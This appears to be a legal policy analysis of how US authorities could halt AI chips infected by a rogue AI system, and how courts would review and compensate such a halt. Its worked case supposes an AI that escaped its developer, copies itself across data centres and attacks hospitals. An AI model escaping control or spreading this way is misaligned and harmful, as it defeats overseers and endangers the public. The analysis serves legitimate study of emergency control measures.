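The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, already issues orders to turn machines off. On 13 December 2020, after hackers corrupted updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, CISA told federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected copies immediately and report back by noon the next day.

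CISA gets this power from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which deals with protecting the government's own systems. CISA's directives bind the heads of federal agencies. They can also cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but they largely exclude military and intelligence systems. The Act gives CISA no power over a private company that runs computers for itself or for private customers.

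In March 2021, after the attack on Microsoft Exchange servers, CISA ordered federal agencies to update their servers or disconnect them. Private owners received only an advisory from CISA and the FBI, along with software tools from Microsoft. When hundreds of private servers remained infected, the government needed a court order to clean them. CISA can use subpoenas to identify and warn the owners of certain vulnerable devices, but it cannot order them to shut anything down.

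### Warrants, electricity and presidential power in the worked case

The case for a warrant depends on how the system escaped. If investigators found messages suggesting that an employee of the developer had released it on purpose, they could apply to a judge for warrants covering the 25,000 domestic accelerators. Agents could then have the machines switched off without any stop command. They would probably need the owner's staff to do it safely, because a site that large has complicated power and cooling systems. If the escape looked like an accident, a careful judge might find no probable cause, however dangerous the system had become.

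A remote-access warrant might let agents delete the rogue system and leave the chips working, which would be better for the owner than a halt. But agents would need a reliable way into every infected machine. In the Exchange and PlugX operations, they sent commands through the hackers' own software, and a rogue AI system might not include anything they could use that way. The system could also copy itself back onto a cleaned machine that was still connected to an infected one.

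The warrants in the PlugX operation covered only computers in the United States, and Rule 41 gives American judges no clear power to authorize searches of foreign data centres. For the 15,000 accelerators abroad, officials would have to ask police in each host country to act under local law. France led the PlugX operation, so such cooperation is realistic, but French police and the FBI had months to prepare.

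The Secretary of Energy could lawfully cut the electricity to the domestic site only if the grid were under attack or in imminent danger of attack. The President could then sign a directive under section 215A, and the utility could open the circuit within minutes. The 25,000 accelerators would switch to batteries and generators, which might run for a day or more unless the owner obeyed a second order to shut them down.

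If the 5,000 foreign-owned accelerators were attacking American hospitals and their owner refused to act, the President could consider a military cyber operation against them. Without a warrant or a statute, he could stop the 25,000 at home only by sending officers into a private building and defending the decision in court afterwards. If the machines were disabling hospitals when the officers arrived, a judge might accept that he was repelling an attack, but if they were only making copies of the system, the seizure would be very hard to distinguish from Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

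## How courts would review a halt

A halt could begin and end before any judge ruled on it. The fastest remedy for a chip owner is a temporary restraining order, which suspends a government order for up to 14 days while both sides prepare for a fuller hearing. Judges can grant one within hours, but usually take a few days because they want to hear from the government first. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case, normally takes weeks.

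The steel companies challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills about as fast as anyone could. He announced it on 8 April 1952, and their lawyers went to a judge's home that night. Another judge refused a restraining order the next day. A third ruled for the companies on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended his ruling a day later. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies on 2 June, 55 days after the announcement, and the government had held the mills for most of that time.

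A more recent comparison is Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label. Defense Secretary Hegseth imposed the label under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse an emergency request and 200 days to decide the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a halt idled 25,000 accelerators that rent for $2 per chip per hour, their owner would lose $20.4 million in revenue in 17 days and $33.6 million in 28.

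### Who could sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The owner of halted chips easily meets this test. A cloud company that runs somebody else's machines can point to lost revenue and broken contracts. A chip maker has standing once the government orders it to sign a stop command, and it can sue without first disobeying and being prosecuted. If officials order only the data centres to shut down, the maker has lost nothing directly and would struggle to show standing.

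Customers are in a harder position because a halt order affects them through the operator. If an operator shuts down more machines than the order requires, as Anthropic shut out Americans in June 2026, the government will say that the operator caused the harm. The customer can cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court accepted an injury that depended on third parties' predictable reactions to a government decision. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for six users of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, who had sued after the Treasury put the program under IEEPA sanctions. Legion LegalTech also sued as a customer, over Fable 5, but dropped its case before any ruling.

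The foreign owner of the 5,000 accelerators in the worked case could argue that officials had exceeded their authority under a statute, but it would probably have no constitutional claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. A foreign company with property or a substantial presence in the United States has a stronger basis for a constitutional claim.

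Anyone who wants a halt lifted immediately must also show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment would not repair. Lost rental income alone often doesn't qualify. An owner would have a better argument if customers were leaving permanently, or if it had no realistic way to recover its losses from the government.

A judge may refuse to suspend a halt even if it would cause the chips' owner irreparable harm, because the judge also weighs the harm to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic would likely suffer "some irreparable harm" but refused to suspend the label. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a conflict. If the chips were infected,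 a judge would similarly weigh the money the owner would lose if the halt were wrongly left in place against the risk that the system could spread to machines nobody can find if the halt were wrongly lifted. An owner whose chips showed no sign of infection would have a much better chance of getting the halt suspended.

### When the halt ends before the case does

If officials lift a halt after ten days, judges would ordinarily dismiss an owner's suit to end the halt as moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes.

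The government cannot always avoid a ruling by reversing the challenged action, though. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the FBI had put an American on the No Fly List, then removed him while his lawsuit was pending. The Supreme Court let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this principle in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. The officials still defended the label and had refused to accept an injunction against it, so she saw a real chance that they would impose it again.

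A court can also hear a finished dispute if disputes of that kind are too short to litigate in time and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect another one. The Supreme Court considered two years too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), so a halt of a few days meets the first condition. A reasonable expectation of another halt is harder to prove. An owner whose machines were infected once, by a system that engineers have since erased, might lose on this point. The owner would have a stronger case if officials had renewed the halt several times or claimed a continuing power to order one. Either way, a claim for money survives the end of the halt.

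### How the statute changes the lawsuit

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) generally governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It lets a judge set aside a final agency decision that exceeds the agency's legal powers, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means unreasoned. Congress has limited that review for some of the laws that might authorize a halt.

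| Source of the halt order | Ordinary APA review | What a challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| An agency acting under IEEPA | Yes | The agency misread the law, reasoned badly or skipped a required procedure |
| BIS acting under ECRA | No | A constitutional violation, or the breach of a clear and specific limit in a statute |
| An agency acting under the DPA | Yes, but its regulations are exempt from the APA's rule-making procedures | An error of law, bad reasoning or a breach of the DPA's own procedures |
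| The President personally | No, though a court can stop officials from carrying out the order | The President had no power to give the order, or it violates the Constitution |

The court ruling on the Tornado Cash sanctions shows how strict APA review can be on questions of law. The Treasury had treated small programs on a cryptocurrency network as "property" under IEEPA, although nobody could own them, alter them or switch them off. The appeals court decided for itself what "property" means and held that something nobody can own does not qualify. A judge reviewing a halt under IEEPA could likewise decide, without deferring to the government, whether a cloud customer has an "interest" in a chip or whether "power" includes the technical ability to disable one.

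Owners have far fewer grounds for a challenge if BIS gives the order. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's review provisions. Owners can still bring constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak very clearly before it will treat them as barred. They can also seek ultra vires review, in which a court checks whether an official acted outside the powers that a statute gives. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined ultra vires claims to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute, and said that they rarely succeed.

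In July 2022, the D.C. Circuit considered and rejected two companies' challenges to BIS's export powers because neither company could identify a clear limit that BIS had crossed. FedEx argued that BIS could not punish a delivery company for carrying an illegal export unless the company knew about it. Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that ECRA did not let BIS restrict exports to it over forced labour. A chip owner who argued only that BIS had stretched the word "export" to cover remote access would probably lose for the same reason. The complaint that Commerce skipped the interagency process in section 4817 before its June 2026 order is more promising, because Congress specifically required that process.

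The DPA's exemption from the APA is narrower than ECRA's. Section 4559 exempts DPA regulations from the APA's provisions on how agencies make rules, but not from those on judicial review. An owner who received an allocation order could therefore ask a court to decide whether "allocate" includes "do not use" and whether officials had a sensible reason for including each machine. Section 4559 also normally requires 30 days for public comment, which officials can waive temporarily in urgent and compelling circumstances.

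The President is not an agency under the APA, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Courts usually get around this by directing their orders at the officials who carry out his instructions, as in the steel case, where the defendant was the Secretary of Commerce. But in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Court held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that judges cannot review a choice that a statute leaves to his discretion. Courts can still decide whether the statute gives him the power at all, as they did with the IEEPA tariffs.

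President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company argued that no law allowed this. Lin ruled against Anthropic on that claim because it had cited a few contracting statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President lacked constitutional authority of his own. A chip owner challenging a halt would need to name the legal limit that the President had crossed.

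The President might sign a halt order himself to avoid arbitrary-and-capricious review. This would help only partly, because an agency would probably still choose which machines to halt, and their owner could challenge that choice as the agency's own decision.

### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The best-known modern case applying this rule to national security is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American businesses, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell.

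The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure as unfair. They found that it had been unfair, because Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. The ruling entitled Ralls to a proper chance to argue for keeping the wind farms, but not to keep them, and the parties later settled.

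In an AI emergency, the government would argue that it has no time to hold a hearing before ordering a halt. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine immediately, without a hearing, if it endangered the public. Such a shutdown closely resembles a halt order for AI chips. But the mining law gave inspectors specific standards and required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) sets no such deadline, so a halt order would be more likely to be upheld if officials chose to offer a prompt hearing.

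Courts excuse the lack of a prior hearing only if the emergency is real. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon had shown no emergency that justified labelling Anthropic before hearing from it. She contrasted the label with an asset freeze, where a warning would let the target move its money. The justification for a halt is similar to that for a freeze, since an AI system that is copying itself could spread further while the owner prepared a reply.

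Lin's ruling also shows why even a few minutes of consultation can matter. The Pentagon's main concern in its memorandum was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to the undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and could easily have explained this. Officials listing infected machines could make similar mistakes, such as including a building the operator had emptied the week before. One phone call to the operator would reveal such mistakes without delaying the halt.

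The D.C. Circuit took a more lenient view of much the same events. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court reasoned that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion, explained why, and let the company contest it. Under that approach, a halt order that gave reasons and a way to object would probably satisfy the Fifth Amendment, even if the government did not consult the chips' owner first.

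### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence for a halt might be classified, for example because it would reveal how an intelligence agency detects copies of the system. Section 1702(c) of IEEPA lets the government show such evidence to the judge "ex parte and in camera", meaning privately and without the other side present. The provision applies to determinations under IEEPA and states that it does not create a right to judicial review. ECRA and the DPA have no identical clause, but judges have also accepted classified evidence privately in other cases.

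Courts limit what officials can keep from the owner. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court let the Treasury rely on classified evidence to freeze an Oregon charity's assets. But it also held that the Treasury should have promptly given the charity its reasons and considered providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost on this point because the judges read the secret file and concluded that better procedures would not have changed the result.

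An owner of infected chips needs to know which machines officials suspect and what signs of infection to look for, so that it can check them. It may not need the secret part. If officials withheld even the information needed for that check, the owner could not usefully contest the order, and a judge would have good reason to demand a summary.

### The objection to compelled code

The First Amendment protects people from having to express what they do not believe, and courts have treated computer code as expression. A chip maker could argue that an order to write or sign a stop command forces it to speak. Apple made this argument when it fought the order to help unlock the gunman's iPhone, saying that the government was making it write software contrary to its own views on security. No court ruled on the argument.

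The government would reply that a stop command instructs a machine and conveys no message to a human audience. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports this reply. A federal appeals court held that code is speech but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The court applied a test called intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The government passes this test if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, such as stopping a dangerous AI system, and burdens no more speech than it reasonably needs to.

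The strength of a compelled-speech objection depends on what the government demands. A maker that routinely signs stop commands for customers would have a weak claim, because one more signature expresses almost nothing. An order requiring NVIDIA to write new firmware would be more vulnerable, because its programmers would have to write original code that contradicts the company's public position that kill switches should not exist. If a court treated that as compelled speech in the full sense, the government would have to show a compelling interest and no less restrictive alternative. NVIDIA could then argue that there was such an alternative, since the operators could turn off the machines themselves.

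### Deference on facts and on law

Judges rarely reject the executive's factual judgement about a security threat. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to officials' view that even peaceful training could help terrorist groups, because such predictions rest on information and experience that judges lack. Whether an AI system is dangerous and how fast it might spread are the same kind of question. Courts are supposed to treat the meaning of a statute differently, since *Loper Bright* requires them to interpret the law for themselves.

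In the two rulings on Anthropic's label, judges applied these principles very differently. Lin found the label unlawful under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She thought a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is plainly not a saboteur. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but his papers repeated that conclusion without discussing any alternative.

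In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one, under a different law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to guard against foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

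Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had suggested a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The law firm adds that the court would resolve ambiguity in the statute in the government's favour because of the security concerns. That is in tension with *Loper Bright*. If other courts adopted the D.C. Circuit's approach, the government could more easily defend a broad reading of "allocate" in the DPA or of a threat's foreign "source" in IEEPA.

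The decision may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

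Both courts were also reviewing a decision about what the government buys. Officials have wide freedom to choose suppliers, and a company that loses a contract can still sell to others. A halt order would stop an owner from using its property, so even judges who upheld the label might examine a halt more closely.

Courts would also look at whether officials acted as if the danger were real. Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest", yet the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. An official wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the label. The day after the Pentagon finalized the label, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the security explanation was a pretext for punishing a critic. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts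 must learn to separate genuine security judgements from such pretexts.

A real outbreak would leave better evidence, such as network logs and reports from other victims. A hurried two-page memorandum written before the order, listing the machines and the alternatives officials considered, would help the government more than a long one written for the lawsuit. Officials would weaken their case if they shut down a company's chips as an emergency while a federal agency kept renting identical chips in the same building.

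### What a court could order

While the halt lasts, a judge can narrow it or attach conditions without lifting it entirely. The judge could exempt machines that an independent engineer has found to be uninfected, require officials to justify the halt again every few days, or order them to hand over the unclassified evidence by the next morning. Such measures reduce the owner's losses and keep the infected machines off. If the order is subject to the APA, a court can also postpone its effective date, but this is useful only if the halt has not yet begun.

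A chipmaker ordered to send a stop command has to seek court review faster than anyone else, because an injunction against sending the command is useless once the company has sent it. If the company waits for a ruling before complying, it risks prosecution and the system keeps spreading.

If one owner won in court, the ruling would normally lift the halt only for that owner's chips. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for people who are not parties to the case. The Court left open whether judges can cancel an agency's order for everyone under the APA. Owners could not use that route against a BIS order, because ECRA excludes the APA's remedies along with its standards of review.

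A judge who found a halt unlawful might still hesitate to cancel it. When the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in several security listings, including that of the Chinese sensor maker Hesai in August 2026, it sent the listings back for officials to correct and left them in force in the meantime. Judge Lin refused to leave Anthropic's label in force, because the legal errors were substantive and five months without the label had caused no visible harm. The case for leaving a halt of infected chips in force is stronger, since restarting the chips might release the system again.

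After the halt, the owner could ask a court to declare it unlawful and issue an injunction against another one. To get the injunction, the owner would have to show that it had suffered irreparable injury, that money would be inadequate, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an injunction. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a permanent injunction on this basis and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days. If agents took the machines under a search warrant, the owner could ask the court to return them under Rule 41(g). But if a stop command had permanently disabled the chips, no court order could restart them, and the owner could only ask for money.

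## Who pays for a wrongful halt

Nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented. The Tucker Act of 1887 allows claims based on the Constitution or a contract, and the larger claims go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for some harm that federal employees cause through negligence.

The owner of halted chips would probably start with a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The owner would need to prove that the halt took the chips rather than merely regulated their use, but not that officials had made a mistake.

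### Gold mines and coal mines

The gold-mine closures of the Second World War are the closest precedent for a halt. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), mine owners sought compensation in the U.S. Supreme Court for the War Production Board's order of 8 October 1942, which gave them 7 days to stop new work and 60 days to stop nearly everything else. The Board hoped that equipment and skilled miners would move to copper and other metals that the armed forces needed. The closures lasted until 30 June 1945. The government estimated that losing the case could cost it $30 million to $60 million.

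The owners lost. The government only wanted them to stop using scarce equipment and labour. It had not occupied or used the mines, and it did not need the gold. The Court added that temporary economic restrictions are insignificant compared with the uncompensated loss of life in war. The owner of halted chips is in much the same position as the mine owners, because it keeps its machines and nobody else uses them. Since closing a mine for almost 33 months was not a taking, turning off a data centre for three days probably isn't either.

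Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought the closure gave the government everything it could have gained by seizing the mines and leaving them idle, which would have required compensation. A chip owner could repeat that argument and add that the majority relied heavily on the war. But infected chips might endanger people, which the gold mines did not. In a later case, *M&J Coal Co. v. United States* (1995), as summarized by the law reporter ELR, a federal appeals court held that an order to stop mining coal was not a taking. The mining had damaged the ground under people's homes, and the company had never owned a right to endanger the residents.

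The government has to pay when it takes over a business. On 1 May 1943 it seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It made the managers its agents and had them fly the American flag at every mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this was a taking, although the seizure lasted less than six months. The company recovered only $2,241.26 of its $36,128.96 operating loss, about 6 per cent, because the lower court found that government control had caused only that part.

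These cases are a reason not to use a federal clean-up team to make a halt look like an "allocation" under the DPA. The government would be taking possession of the machines, as it did with the coal mines, so it would be more likely to owe compensation.

When the Court of Claims ruled for the mine owners in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones dissented and would have denied them compensation. But he conceded that the wartime allocation law did not authorize the clause in the gold-mine order directly ordering mines to close. He thought that the clauses forbidding the use of scarce materials were valid and that they would have closed the mines anyway. His reasoning weakens the order as a precedent for reading "allocate" to cover a halt, and suggests that officials should forbid the use of listed machines instead of ordering a data centre to close.

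### Destroying property in an emergency

A stop command that permanently disabled a chip would destroy property, which ordinarily gives the owner a stronger claim to compensation. The main exception comes from *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the American army blew up oil depots there to keep the enemy from using them. The government paid for fuel and vehicles, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for the depots.

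Harlan later described *Caltex* as a case about an extraordinary situation in a theatre of war. Outside war, courts have sometimes denied compensation for destruction that was necessary to stop an immediate danger. The Supreme Court held in 1880 that Boston did not have to compensate the owner of a building that firefighters had blown up to stop a fire. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled against a Texas woman whose house police wrecked while pursuing an armed fugitive, because the damage was objectively necessary to prevent imminent harm to people. Officials who permanently disabled a chip would have trouble meeting that test if they could have switched it off for a few days instead.

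### Whether a stop command is a physical intrusion

Newer cases give owners a better argument when the government or someone it authorizes enters their property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule took the farmers' right to exclude people, so the state had to pay. Under this decision, even a temporary physical occupation is automatically a taking, according to a commentary in Reason. Courts apply a looser test to restrictions on how owners use their own property, considering the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

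A chip owner could argue that a stop command also violates the right to exclude, because the signal enters the machine without permission and lets someone other than the owner control it. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule on physical takings protects movable property as well as land, so the argument does not fail just because chips are movable.

The government would reply that nobody occupies a halted chip, because the command lasts a fraction of a second and the machine then sits idle, like a closed gold mine. *Cedar Point* also makes exceptions for isolated intrusions, which courts may treat as ordinary trespass, and for entries the law has long allowed to avert a public disaster. The government has the better argument when the halt is short and leaves the chip unharmed.

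The government's argument against owing compensation is weaker if the method of halting the chips leaves something behind. New firmware that lets an outsider control the chip after the emergency resembles the cable television equipment in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). The Supreme Court found a taking in that case because the equipment stayed attached to a building, even though it took up very little room. An order to keep a copy of the rogue system running for researchers to study would be more intrusive, because the owner would have to host a program it wanted to remove.

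If a court treats the halt as a restriction on use, the owner's loss will probably look too small to count as a taking. A three-day halt takes up less than 0.2 per cent of a chip's working life if the chip lasts five years. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

### Compensation for an illegal halt

The government might argue that it owes nothing because the halt was illegal. It made this argument after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stopped landlords across the country from evicting tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court indicated in August 2021 that the CDC almost certainly lacked the power to do so. When landlords then sought compensation, the government replied that an unauthorized act cannot be a taking for which it must pay.

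In August 2024, the Federal Circuit held 2–1 in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* that the government can be liable for a taking even if the official who caused it acted unlawfully. The official must have acted within the normal scope of the job, for instance by applying a statute in good faith, and Congress must not have clearly forbidden the act. The court also held that making landlords house tenants who did not pay could be a physical taking. The ruling let the landlords' suit proceed but did not award them money.

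The older cases that the Federal Circuit discussed show when a chip owner might win or lose a claim for compensation. When a Secretary of War took land for a dam that lay partly outside the area Congress had approved, the government still had to pay. By analogy, if officials included a few uninfected machines in a halt, the government would not avoid liability just because those machines fell outside the officials' powers. But when an army general took property before the Secretary of War had approved it, the government owed nothing for the period before approval, because Congress had given the power only to the Secretary. A chip owner could likewise go unpaid if the wrong official signed the halt order.

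In another of those cases, the statute allowed a taking only in a war or a special national emergency, and neither existed. The government could cite that case if the President closed a wire facility under section 706 without a threat of war. The more clearly Congress had ruled out the halt, the harder it would be for the owner to collect compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the gold-mine case that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, but an injunction would not help an owner whose chips are already running again.

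*Darby* may not settle the issue. The full court refused to rehear the case on 6 June 2025, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The property news site Bisnow reports that Judge Raymond Chen agreed with the result but wrote that only the Supreme Court could clarify what "authorized" means in takings law. The Justice Department has since stopped trying to reverse the decision, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, so the Supreme Court would need another case to clarify the term.

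### The promise in section 706(e)

Section 706 of the Communications Act is unusual because it expressly promises compensation. Under subsection (e) of the U.S. Code text, the President must determine just compensation for the government's "use or control" of a station or facility and certify the amount to Congress, which has to provide the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for whatever more it believes it is owed.

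Subsection (e) does not mention closing a facility or removing its equipment. Subsections (c) and (d) list closure separately from use or control by a government department, so the natural reading is that Congress promised to pay only when the government ran the facility itself. An owner could argue that the comma before "upon just compensation to the owners" in subsection (d) makes those words apply to closures too, but this argument is weak because subsection (e) specifies the acts for which the President must determine compensation.

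The Constitution may still require compensation when the statute doesn't. If the government removed an owner's accelerators and kept them, that would be a physical taking under almost any reading of the cases. Shutting the building with the accelerators inside would be much closer to the wartime order that closed gold mines, which the Supreme Court held was not a taking in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958).

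### Negligence by federal officials

An owner might prefer to show that officials were careless, for example that they listed the wrong machines. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some negligence under the law of the state where it happened. But its discretionary function exception bars claims based on an official's choice, even a bad one, if the choice involved policy judgment.

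Courts apply the exception in two steps. They first ask whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what the official had to do. If it did and the official disobeyed, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind of choice that policy considerations could influence, such as weighing safety against cost. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because the family claimed that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required.

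Most decisions about a halt would fall within the discretionary function exception. Officials would weigh public safety against private loss when deciding whether to act on incomplete evidence, how many sites to include and how long to wait before restarting them. They would also have few specific instructions to disobey, since no rules for halting chips exist. An owner would have a better claim if a government technician mistyped a serial number and shut down the wrong building, because that mistake would not involve a policy choice.

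Even that claim is uncertain. In 2017 an FBI team looking for a gang member raided the wrong house in Atlanta. The Supreme Court revived the family's case in 2025 but left a lower court to decide whether the exception covered the mistake.

Other parts of the Act would exclude more of the loss. It bars claims for interference with contracts, which would make it hard to recover business lost when customers left. It also bars claims that arise in a foreign country, which would probably rule out claims for the 15,000 accelerators abroad in the worked case. And it covers only the acts of government employees, so it would not normally cover a mistake by a chip maker's engineer acting on a government order.

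### Protection for companies that obey

A company that carries out a halt may face lawsuits from its customers, but section 1702(a)(3) of IEEPA gives it broad protection. Complying with an order under the Act discharges the company's obligation to the extent of its compliance, and no court may hold it liable for what it does in good faith in reliance on the Act. A cloud company that turned off the machines listed in an order would be well protected, but less so if it used the order as a pretext to shut down an unprofitable nearby site that the order didn't cover.

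Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The wording seems to cover claims by anyone the halt harms, but the Justice Department has argued that it protects companies only against customers whose orders the government displaced or delayed. On that reading, a cloud company could use section 707 as a defense against a customer who lost computing time, but not against a patient who suffered because the halt stopped a hospital's scheduling system.

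The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) left the scope of section 707 open. During the Vietnam War, the government had used the DPA to obtain Agent Orange, which the military sprayed to kill vegetation. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on it. In 1984 the manufacturers settled for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and a smaller company, Thompson, about $3.1 million. The two companies, which had also spent more than $9 million on their defence, asked the government to reimburse them.

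The government had compelled Thompson to make the chemical under threat of fines, dictated the specifications and partly seized its plant. The justices still ruled against both companies by six votes to two. They held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity": it gives a company a defence in court but does not require the government to repay it if the defence fails. They also found that the government had not implicitly promised to repay Thompson, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided.

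A chip maker should be wary if an official promises by telephone during an emergency that the government will cover its losses, because the official probably has no power to make that promise. Some statutes allow the government to promise reimbursement expressly in some defence contracts, and a maker could negotiate such a promise before an emergency.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Hercules*, thought the companies should have a chance to prove an implicit promise, partly because they claimed the government knew more than they did about the chemical's dangers. A chip maker could make the same claim about a rogue AI system if officials kept the evidence secret. The claim would be harder to make about the stop command, because the maker knows far better than the government what the command might do to its chips.

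### Contracts and informal requests

Export control law has no clear equivalent of these protections, so a company that obeyed a BIS letter would depend mainly on its contracts. Many cloud contracts excuse a company when government action prevents it from providing the service, and many also limit refunds to a share of the monthly fee. If a contract doesn't cover this situation, courts may still excuse a company from performing if a government order made performance impracticable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, this applies even if the order is invalid. But the company must act in good faith, which may include trying to avoid the order where that is reasonable.

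These defences cover only the performance that the order prevents. If an order covered only foreign customers, a cloud company that could identify them would find it hard to excuse cutting off every customer, which is what Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A company that halts its chips at an official's request takes a greater risk than one that is ordered to. Without an order, it may have no statutory protection from liability, and its customers can argue that it chose to break their contracts. It would also struggle to claim compensation for a taking, because it gave up the use of its machines voluntarily. Car dealers brought *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) after the government pressed General Motors and Chrysler to cut their dealer networks. The Federal Circuit held that government pressure on another company can support a takings claim if it is coercive, but not if it is only persuasion.

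During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had informally asked it to put military work first. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that the company could rely on those requests in its defence. But officials could have issued formal DPA orders if the company had refused. A chip company could not be sure of the same result if the official requesting a halt had no clear power to order one, so it would be safer to ask for a written order naming the statute and the machines.

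### Foreign owners

An American company can bring a takings claim over property it owns abroad, but a foreign company usually cannot. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman in Uzbekistan claimed that local officials had destroyed her cafeteria at the request of the American embassy next door. The Federal Circuit rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection with the United States. A claim by the foreign owner of the 5,000 accelerators in the worked case would probably fail for the same reason, unless the owner did significant business in the United States.

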